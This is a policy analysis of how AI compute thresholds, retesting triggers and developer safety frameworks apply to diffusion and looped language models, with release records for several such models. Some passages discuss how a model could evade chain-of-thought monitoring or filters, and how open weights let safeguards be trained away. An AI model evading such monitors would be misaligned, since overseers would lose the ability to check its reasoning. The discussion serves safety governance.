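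New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same test. The version the legislature first passed also required compute costs above $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue now determines which developers count as large. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 an assessor should treat it as about to apply.

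According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the New York law defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training used more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can serve many purposes, and it need not be a transformer. Including integer operations is a sensible precaution, since chips can also do much of a model's arithmetic in whole numbers. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly in integers could argue that those operations don't count toward it.

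Both example models are far below these thresholds. To reach them, iLLaDA would have needed about 170 times as much training compute and Nanbeige about 100 times as much. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's 10²³ rule of thumb that would bring in small models with unusual designs.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", uses a model's cyber capabilities, rather than compute, to decide whether it is covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that federal agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National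 Security Agency administers the tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

A capability test is in principle the best way to handle new architectures, because it measures the ability that worries regulators. It would cover a small looped model that was very good at breaking into networks, and not a huge model that wasn't. But outsiders cannot apply the test, because the tasks and the passing score are secret. They also cannot check whether the tests suit a diffusion model, or which settings the testers use for a model whose ability varies with the number of loops. The test measures only one kind of danger, so a model would not become "covered" for making it easier to build a biological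 weapon.

The framework is officially voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing scheme, but events since then make it doubtful that this holds in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer with a very capable model should probably expect the government's attention whether or not it volunteers.

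| Scope test | iLLaDA, about 5.8 × 10²³ | Nanbeige4.2-3B, about 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule of thumb for general-purpose models: above 10²³ and generates language, images or video | Meets it | Meets it |
| EU presumption of systemic risk: above 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027: above 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| US executive order: classified cyber tests | No public answer | No public answer |

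### Compute as a proxy for capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, sets out the case for using training compute to decide which models the law covers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate the amount in advance. Third parties such as cloud companies can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so the rules mostly fall on companies that can afford to comply.

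The early estimate is the most convincing of these advantages because it gives regulators and evaluators time to prepare. A company also can't lower its figure by testing the model half-heartedly, as it could with a benchmark score. The figure is fairly hard to dispute once everyone agrees on what to count.

Agreeing on which computation to count is hard. The Commission includes the computation used to generate private training data, even for samples that the developer later throws away. It excludes the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 10²⁴ to generate answers from it, and trains a smaller model on those answers with 8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold even if the model has learned most of what the teacher can do. The count has to stop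 somewhere, and including every earlier model that contributed to a new one would be very complicated, but this exclusion leaves a large gap.

Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now train models on their own attempts and on other models' output. In one small example, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on a set of standard tests before instruction tuning, against 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B, whose training took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations by the short formula. So at this scale the two generation schemes got similar results from roughly similar compute, although their training data differed. After instruction tuning, Qwen led 77.1 to 67.1. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen had and iLLaDA did not.

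Anthropic's 2026 models are much stronger evidence against a fixed threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier, but none of them were frontier models as SB 53 defines the term. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since under the New York wording, at least, that depends on having trained one model above the threshold. But a duty that applied only to frontier models would miss some of the most capable systems in the world.

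Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also reports that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outside assessors usually have only such estimates, so they could wrongly believe that a law covers a model and that the developer therefore had to test it.

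As algorithms improve, models of a given ability need less compute and can fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in four years with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. The small savings from looping that Raschka cites add only slightly to this effect. Ordinary-looking transformers with better data and training methods probably weaken the thresholds far more than new architectures do.

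Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues instead recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it as developers use more compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities fits this second purpose better, because it refers to the most advanced models of the day. But the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ already looks too low for that. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. California's threshold is ten times higher and already misses some frontier models. No single threshold would fix both problems, because compute no longer tracks capability closely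 enough.

The Commission must update the EU's threshold when technology makes that necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July text still had the original number.

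Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that the EU's approach does not appear "technology neutral". He is only partly right, because the operations in looped and diffusion models can both be counted and the same limit applies to both. But a model can stay under the limit more easily if its design gets more ability out of each training operation or does more of its work after training. The compute thresholds don't include the computation a model uses to answer its users, so a developer could raise a looped model from four loops per token to 32 without bringing it any closer to a threshold.

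## Finding what requires a new evaluation

Whether a developer must evaluate a model again after changing it depends on the wording of company policies, the EU's code of practice and state law. None of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's policy, the EU code or California's SB 53 requires new tests simply because a developer has changed the architecture or the generation scheme. Other clauses can still apply to such a change, mainly if it makes the model more capable or undermines the developer's reasons for calling the model safe.

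### What the companies have promised

Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies, and every policy METR studied for its original 2024 report used such thresholds. The companies also commit to evaluating whether a model is getting close to a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so it makes sense that the laws have a similar emphasis.

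Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. Between reports, the company will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It will do the same within 30 days of judging that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A redesigned model with the same abilities and risks would not be covered until the next Risk Report, which could be months away.

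Anthropic's policy used to include a compute trigger. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. The interval had been three months, but the company found that this led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

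Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the amount of computation, so a more efficient architecture could set off the old trigger even if the developer used no more chips. But the trigger wouldn't have detected a design that made the model's reasoning harder to read without making the model more efficient.

In its current policy, Anthropic commits to either keeping its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. If the company relied on monitoring written reasoning and then released a model that wrote down much less of its reasoning, it would have to disclose any noteworthy change in the safeguard, but could do so after the release.

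OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers new and updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on this version, finds its structure sensible but objects that its sections on safeguards generally omit the required level of assurance.

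An assessor should check which version of the developer's safety framework applied when a model came out. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*.

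OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document "the foundation" of its approach. Under the new framework, the company will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI commits less firmly to lighter tests, which it "may from time to time" run, for example when it releases an updated model. The published framework is only the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version could contain firmer commitments.

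### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, applies to models with systemic risk. Its rules on retesting are much more detailed than those in the company policies.

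Signatories must run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, or inference compute, which is the computation used to run the model. The Code also requires a full assessment before release and whenever a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples of such grounds include:

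- a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what tools and resources it can use
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to behaviour outside the test environment

The list is not exhaustive and does not include a change of architecture. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the justification, the developer must finish the full assessment before making the changed model available. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

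Architecture matters more in the reporting rules. The model report must describe the architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from the architectures of the developer's other models on the market. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, the information needed to understand material changes in risk. The Code suggests that the report summarize any novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities, and note if the chain of thought has become "less legible by humans". The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the architecture. The office should therefore learn about a redesign even if nobody tests the model again. The public might not learn about it, because the published summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

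The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would stop holding. If one of them occurs, the developer has grounds to reassess the model. A developer whose argument depends on readable reasoning could list the loss of that readability and so, in effect, create its own design trigger. For anyone with access to the full report, this list is worth reading early because it shows which changes the developer considers important.

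A developer must review its whole framework if the way it develops models will change materially and it can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. Otherwise, the review is due every 12 months.

### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces the burden for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

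To qualify for a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions. The first is that the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The second is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The third is that the two models have no known differences in characteristics, including "relevant architectural details", that the developer could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk.

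If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, either before release or for monitoring afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report for a model that qualifies, but it must still justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office.

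Of these rules, only the condition on known differences makes architecture directly relevant to how much outside testing a model gets. It could also reward ignorance, because the first company to use a design may not know of any added danger. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement errors. A developer using a generation scheme for the first time would find it hard to justify such a margin without testing the effects of the change, and matching benchmark scores shouldn't be enough to justify it.

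### California's "substantially modified" models

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report.

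This gives developers a lot of freedom, and OpenAI has explained little publicly. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's framework for SB 53, but its rule on updating reports covers models "subject to the EU AI Act". The framework has no separate test for a substantial modification under California law. Switching from writing token by token to diffusion would seem substantial on an ordinary reading, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute this if it judged only by changes in capability.

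The table sorts the main rules by type of trigger.

| Trigger | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Risk Report every three to six months | Decision every six months on whether to update | Yearly review of the framework, not of each model |
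| Compute | Suggested as a trigger for light tests | None in the current policy | None specified | Determines coverage only |
| Capability | Material change | "Significantly more capable" model | Material change | Left to the company's framework |
| Modification | Full assessment before release if the change undermines the safety justification | No separate trigger | Light tests possible for an updated model | New report for a "substantially modified" model |
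| Incident | Serious incidents and near misses can require reassessment | No trigger for retesting specified | A serious incident can require an update | Requires incident reports, not new tests |
| Design | Must be reported, and can rule out the "similarly safe" exemption | None | None | None specified |

### Variants released without a new card

Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by letting it use more computation for each answer. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a higher-compute version of its o3 model, without a separate system card. The company referred readers to the o3 card because both versions used the same underlying model.

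This policy makes some sense because much of what testers learn about a set of weights, such as what the model knows, probably applies at every compute setting, and a separate card for each would mostly repeat the others. But customers pay for the higher setting because it performs better, and the improvement could extend to dangerous tasks. A model just below a threshold at its normal setting might exceed it at a higher one.

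The EU rules support the second argument. The Code includes an "increase in inference compute" among the changes that can make a new assessment necessary. Under the Code, evaluators should also adapt the amount of computation when they try to bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI gives further post-training as its example of how capabilities can change, and doesn't mention inference compute. But it treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, which is sensible but doesn't replace testing the version customers can buy.

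A developer can settle most of this dispute by testing the highest setting it sells and publishing the results in one card for all settings. The same approach would work for looped models and other designs with adjustable computation. But the highest setting might not be the worst for every risk. A diffusion model running very few steps could be less capable but also less reliable at refusing harmful requests, so testers should check the lowest setting too.

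### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

Most of these clauses depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial". *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to measure how much a modification has changed a model's behaviour, to help regulators decide when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act. Although written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, the study is not official policy.

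Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four cognitive domains from its success on tasks of increasing difficulty. They then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose the original model has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 4, and the modified one has 4, 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4, so an overall score would show no change. The distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, because the model got one level worse in the third domain and one level better in the fourth. Using the largest single difference would give 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it takes every domain into account. Also, when successive updates move each ability in a consistent direction, the distances between updates add up to the total distance, so a series of small changes still shows up as a large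 one.

The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement. For each question, testers multiply the probabilities the two models give to each option and add up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They then correct for the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

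CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If every question has k options and the models give average probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the correct answer, the expected agreement is:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

A simpler version of CAPA uses only the chosen answers. Imagine two models that each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they choose the same option on 94 questions, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.88. If they agree on only 64, CAPA is 0.25. The models have the same benchmark scores in both cases but are much less alike in the second.

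CAPA can work with masked diffusion models if it compares the probabilities of the option labels, such as A or B, instead of the written answers, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. LLaDA gives only a bound on the probability of a whole text, but a masked diffusion model can give a label's probability directly if the label is a single token and the only blank. This comparison covers one prediction instead of the many refinement steps the model would use to write a long answer.

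Testing every modified model is a lot of work, so the researchers also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data used for the modification. They propose choosing one method of modification, applying it at different strengths to several models and measuring how much their capability profiles change. If a proxy predicts the change well, regulators could set a threshold for it. Each method needs its own check, since a fine-tuning technique that uses few resources can change behaviour as much as one that uses many. A proxy based on ordinary fine-tuning could therefore badly underestimate the effects of converting a model to diffusion.

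The study also distinguishes between changing a model and changing how someone runs it. Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) count as changes to the model, while prompts, tools and sampling methods do not, even if they improve performance. Conversion to diffusion involves fine-tuning, so it counts as a change to the model, but a developer could argue that the number of refinement steps is only a sampling setting. The distinction may help regulators keep track of models, but it's a poor guide to when a model needs more tests.

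Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how different a model must be to count as "new", because any choice would involve legal and policy judgements. They also acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. That omission is the biggest gap for evaluating new designs, because a redesigned model might score the same as before on capability tests but follow instructions less reliably or reveal less of its reasoning.

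### A worked example: conversion to diffusion

A hypothetical large developer has signed the EU Code and trained an autoregressive model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It fully assessed the model and released it. It then uses another 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 percent of the original amount, to turn the model into a diffusion language model. The new version scores about the same on benchmarks, and the developer wants to release it next month.

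Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's later changes to a model are part of the same model's lifecycle, so the diffusion version would probably count as a new version of an existing model. The developer therefore has to check whether the conversion materially undermines its earlier justification, and can't assume beforehand that the old assessment is enough or that it needs a completely new one.

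Similar scores suggest that the model's capabilities haven't changed much, but the safety argument may have relied on more than low capability. Suppose the original report cited a filter that stops dangerous answers as the model writes them, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought. If the filter needs text to arrive in order, or the diffusion version's working no longer shows how it reached an answer, that part of the safety argument no longer holds. The conversion is a deliberate change, so under the Code the developer would have to complete the full assessment before release. It could reuse earlier results that still apply, such as an analysis of who might misuse the model.

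The developer might instead claim that the diffusion version is "similarly safe or safer". The Code allows comparisons between individual versions, so the original could serve as the reference model. The benchmark condition looks easy to meet, but the developer would also need to show that it knows of no design difference likely to increase the risk materially. A weakened filter or monitor could well be such a difference. The claim would be much more plausible if the original safety argument didn't rely on a filter or monitor.

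SB 53 requires a new transparency report if the conversion is a substantial modification by the developer's own criteria. Under Anthropic's policy, a new version with similar capability would not lead to an off-cycle analysis, but the next Risk Report would cover it if it were still publicly available. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing an updated model could prompt light tests, and if the EU AI Act covers the model, a weakened safety case would require an updated report.

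The EU clauses would require the developer to tell the AI Office about the change, and quite possibly to test the model again. The company policies would guarantee much less before release. An assessor should ask for the original safety justification, cross out every argument that depends on the model writing token by token, and check whether the remaining arguments still support the conclusion. If the developer used the "similarly safe" exemption, its explanation should address the conversion specifically.

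If another company did the conversion, the 3 percent of extra compute would be far below the EU's one-third limit, so these rules might not require that company to evaluate the result.

### Does a capability-based framework need a design trigger?

There is a reasonable case against adding a separate evaluation trigger for new architectures. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, and a threshold such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" means the same thing for every architecture. Capability tests should detect any gain in capability from a new design, and without such a gain, a separate trigger would seem to create work for no benefit.

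Rules based on a model's design are also hard to write. Developers constantly adjust attention, normalisation and memory, so a rule that required a new evaluation after every adjustment would apply to almost every release. A list of unusual architectures would soon be out of date. Anthropic removed specific test procedures in 2024 for a similar reason, after finding that new research could make them outdated.

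This is a good argument for keeping thresholds neutral, but it depends on tests and safeguards working equally well for every design. Even with a neutral threshold, an evaluator who runs a diffusion model with too few steps could conclude that it lacks an ability it has. A careful tester could avoid this error by adapting the test, but a framework that doesn't account for design gives the tester no reason to look for it.

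Safeguards are a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) includes expanding chain-of-thought monitoring among its measures for more capable models. The company's risk tiers, which are supposed to be based on capabilities, also refer to this monitoring. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for loss of control partly by being able "to evade chain of thought monitoring".

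It is unclear how to apply that tier to a model that reasons in vectors, because the framework's risk tiers depend on readable reasoning. If the model writes no chain of thought, the monitor has nothing to read, and the model can evade it without any skill at deception. An evaluator could place the model in the higher tier because its reasoning is hidden, or in the lower tier because it hasn't shown any ability to deceive. Both choices are defensible, and they could lead to different safeguards.

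The reply therefore succeeds on safeguards but is weaker on capabilities, because good testing of the finished model can catch most problems there. A design trigger could require the developer to check, before release, whether the old tests and safeguards still work. It wouldn't need to change any threshold or treat new architectures as inherently dangerous. Choosing which changes should require that check is difficult, but that doesn't justify having no check.

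### Models that go on learning after release

A model that updates its weights during use poses a different problem, because it may change without an identifiable release. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish this from a chatbot that remembers facts about a user. In their view, remembered facts change only the model's input, while learning from data or feedback changes the model itself. The stored vectors that Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss would be harder to classify, because they could change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

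Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk AI system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and covered them in the original conformity assessment. High-risk systems include those used in some sensitive decisions about people. The rule doesn't apply directly to general-purpose models, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether regulators could use a similar approach for them. A developer would have to show before release that a given amount of further learning could change the model's behaviour only within certain limits. The researchers know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. Deep learning offers no general guarantee about what a model will learn from data it hasn't seen.

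The Code covers some of the problem. It lists the ability to learn new tasks as a possible source of systemic risk, and requires developers to monitor models after release. A material change in capabilities or tendencies is grounds for a new assessment, whatever caused it. But developers must finish that assessment before users get the changed model only if the change is deliberate. A developer could argue that gradual learning from user feedback isn't deliberate, and so claim the "reasonable amount of time" allowed in other cases.

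The developer also has to notice the change. Light tests at short, fixed intervals would help, and so would saved copies of the weights, which would let testers compare the current model with the one they originally assessed. The six-monthly updates could catch changes these checks miss in the most capable models, but a model that learns every day could change considerably between updates.

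## Tracing how the model was released and who tested it

The rules on retesting leave so much to developers that an assessor also has to find out what happened when a particular model was released. The best way is to use dated documents to establish how people could get the model, what safety evidence the developer published with it, and who outside the company used it first.

How a model is released largely determines what outsiders can check. In a research preview, the developer chooses who gets in and can end access at any time. Anyone with an account can test a model through a paid interface, but they see only the output of the version running that day, after any filters the company applies. Open weights let anyone inspect the model, run it at any setting and repeat a test years later. They also let anyone remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer can't withdraw the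 model.

Launch posts are mostly advertising, so an assessor should also look for a technical report, a model card and the catalogue pages of companies that resell the model. It helps to separate test results from claims that testing took place, since only results show how the model performed. A company may test a model and publish nothing, so missing results don't show that nobody tested it.

### Gemini Diffusion and the Mercury series

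Google announced Gemini Diffusion on May 20, 2025, as an experimental model. Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) covers its speed and coding performance and invites readers to join a waitlist for the demo. The model got little time on stage at Google's developer conference, but Goldman (2025), in *Gemini Diffusion was the sleeper hit of Google I/O*, reported that AI insiders were talking about it. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls measuring the preview at 857 tokens per second and says Google released it only briefly and made no further announcements about it. After that, anyone who wanted to test how well the model refused harmful requests would have needed Google's help.

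In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, Ermon, chief executive of the startup Inception, dates its first Mercury model to February 2025 and calls it the first commercially available diffusion language model. According to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, registered users could try Mercury Coder, a version for programming, and sign up for early access to an interface for developers. Inception did not disclose the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods, so outsiders couldn't estimate the model's training compute with the usual formula or check which legal thresholds it crossed.

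Inception launched Mercury 2 on February 24, 2026, as the first diffusion model built for reasoning. Ermon's launch post, *Introducing Mercury 2*, gives the price and speed and quotes satisfied customers, but includes no safety results. Microsoft resells the model to its cloud customers, and its catalogue entry, Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2*, has no safety results either. Mercury 2 has "tunable reasoning", so any safety result would need to specify the reasoning setting used.

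Ermon writes in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that Inception used customer feedback and failures in real products to improve its tests and focus its training for this next version. This is useful outside testing, but customers mostly notice failures that hurt their products, such as slow or wrong answers. Few would try to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Mercury 3 came out on October 19, 2026, through a chat site, Inception's paid interface and three other companies' services. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks. Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as Mercury 1, but Inception did not disclose Mercury 1's size at its launch.

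Outside companies with early access tested Mercury 3. TinyFish AI ran it on 50 live web-navigation tasks, and the model completed half of them. Octen AI measured a median response time of 2.2 seconds for a search assistant on smart glasses. Inception's post quotes these partners on speed and quality but includes no safety results from them or from Inception. The day after the launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test of the model. That remark concerned performance claims, and one day is little time to publish a test.

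Inception also used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to work on the model itself, making it 16 percent faster on top of the gains by the company's staff, according to Hiner (2026) in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*. An assessor should ask whether those changes affected only the software that runs the model or also what it writes, and whether any safety tests came before or after them.

### DiffusionGemma, iLLaDA and Nanbeige

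Open-weight diffusion models are no longer rare. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes several released within about a year, including Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion family, whose largest model has 35 billion parameters.

DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, comes with more safety evidence than the other models discussed here. Google says on the model card that the model goes through the same safety evaluations as the company's proprietary Gemini models. Google's safety teams took part in the evaluations, which included automated and human tests. These covered child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The testers switched off the safety filters to see how the model behaved by itself. Google reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier generations of Gemma.

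The card gives no figures for any of this. It also compares DiffusionGemma's safety with that of Gemma 3, though a comparison with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that Google converted, would be more useful. Google did compare DiffusionGemma's capabilities with Gemma 4's. Scores fell from 82.6 to 77.6 percent on MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and from 88.3 to 69.1 percent on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, but rose from 8.7 to 11.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. A similar table for refusals would show much more clearly whether the new generation method weakened the model's safety training.

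The model card's safety text refers to results "across all model sizes", but the card describes only one size, so Google may have reused some wording from the wider Gemma family. The card specifies the sampling method for the capability benchmarks but not for the safety tests. It has no results on weapons or hacking, and it doesn't name an outside tester. Engels and colleagues studied how transparent DiffusionGemma's computation is, which is a separate question from whether the model refuses harmful requests.

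The model spread quickly. Nvidia hosted it for free, and the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has shown about 1.95 million downloads in a month. If an outside tester now found a serious flaw, Google could publish a corrected version but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

iLLaDA came out the same month, from researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance. Nie and colleagues released the weights and code and reported capability benchmarks but no safety results. They left reinforcement learning, a stage in which many developers train models to refuse harmful requests, to future work. They do report one fault in the model's behaviour. On some difficult problems, it kept repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me check again" and never answered. They blame training examples that came from reasoning models. Their remedy is to make the model more likely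 to stop thinking as its output gets longer, a change to how they run the model and not to its weights. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them without this adjustment could see different behaviour.

Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company, released Nanbeige4.2-3B, the looped transformer, in July. Its technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, has a group of benchmarks labelled "alignment", but they measure reasoning over long documents, following complex instructions and handling recruitment tasks, not safety. The company took safety into account when it trained the model with reinforcement learning. In the model card, *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, it says it places great emphasis on safety, warns that the model may still produce harmful content, and declines responsibility for the consequences of spreading it. Neither document includes safety results.

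Open weights also don't guarantee that a model is easy to test. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found five bugs that stopped the released model from running on Apple computers with a standard software library. After these were fixed, tasks involving tools still needed too much memory, because the second pass through the layers roughly doubled the peak memory needed for attention. Processing the prompt in chunks allowed a context 2.7 times as long on the same machine, but standard tool-use benchmarks gave reliable results only after further repairs. An evaluator in a hurry could easily have mistaken these faults for a lack of ability in the model.

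The published code already includes parts of the design of Nanbeige4.5, which the company was training for release later in 2026. Evaluators can therefore study those design changes before the model is finished, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

| Model | Date | Route | Published safety results | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion | May 20, 2025 | Research preview with a waitlist | None in the announcement | None named in the announcement |
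| Mercury | February 2025 | Demo for registered users, with early access to a developer interface | Not established | Not established |
| Mercury 2 | February 24, 2026 | Paid interface | None found | None found for safety; customers tried it for speed and quality |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Open weights | Summary in words, without figures | None named on the model card |
| iLLaDA | June 2026 | Open weights | None found | None found |
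| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | Open weights | None found | None found for safety; Halloran tested tool use |
| Mercury 3 | October 19, 2026 | Chat site and paid interface | None found | None found for safety; early-access partners tested performance |

"None found" means that the developer's release documents contain no such results or names, though testing may have taken place. "Not established" is weaker and leaves open whether the developer published results elsewhere.

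### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators usually need more than a public interface to test a new design properly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

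| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, raw chain of thought, versions from during training, a version without refusal training, filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Full internal states and gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, safeguards, statements about internal results | Settings used to run the model, tool configurations, detailed test methods | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
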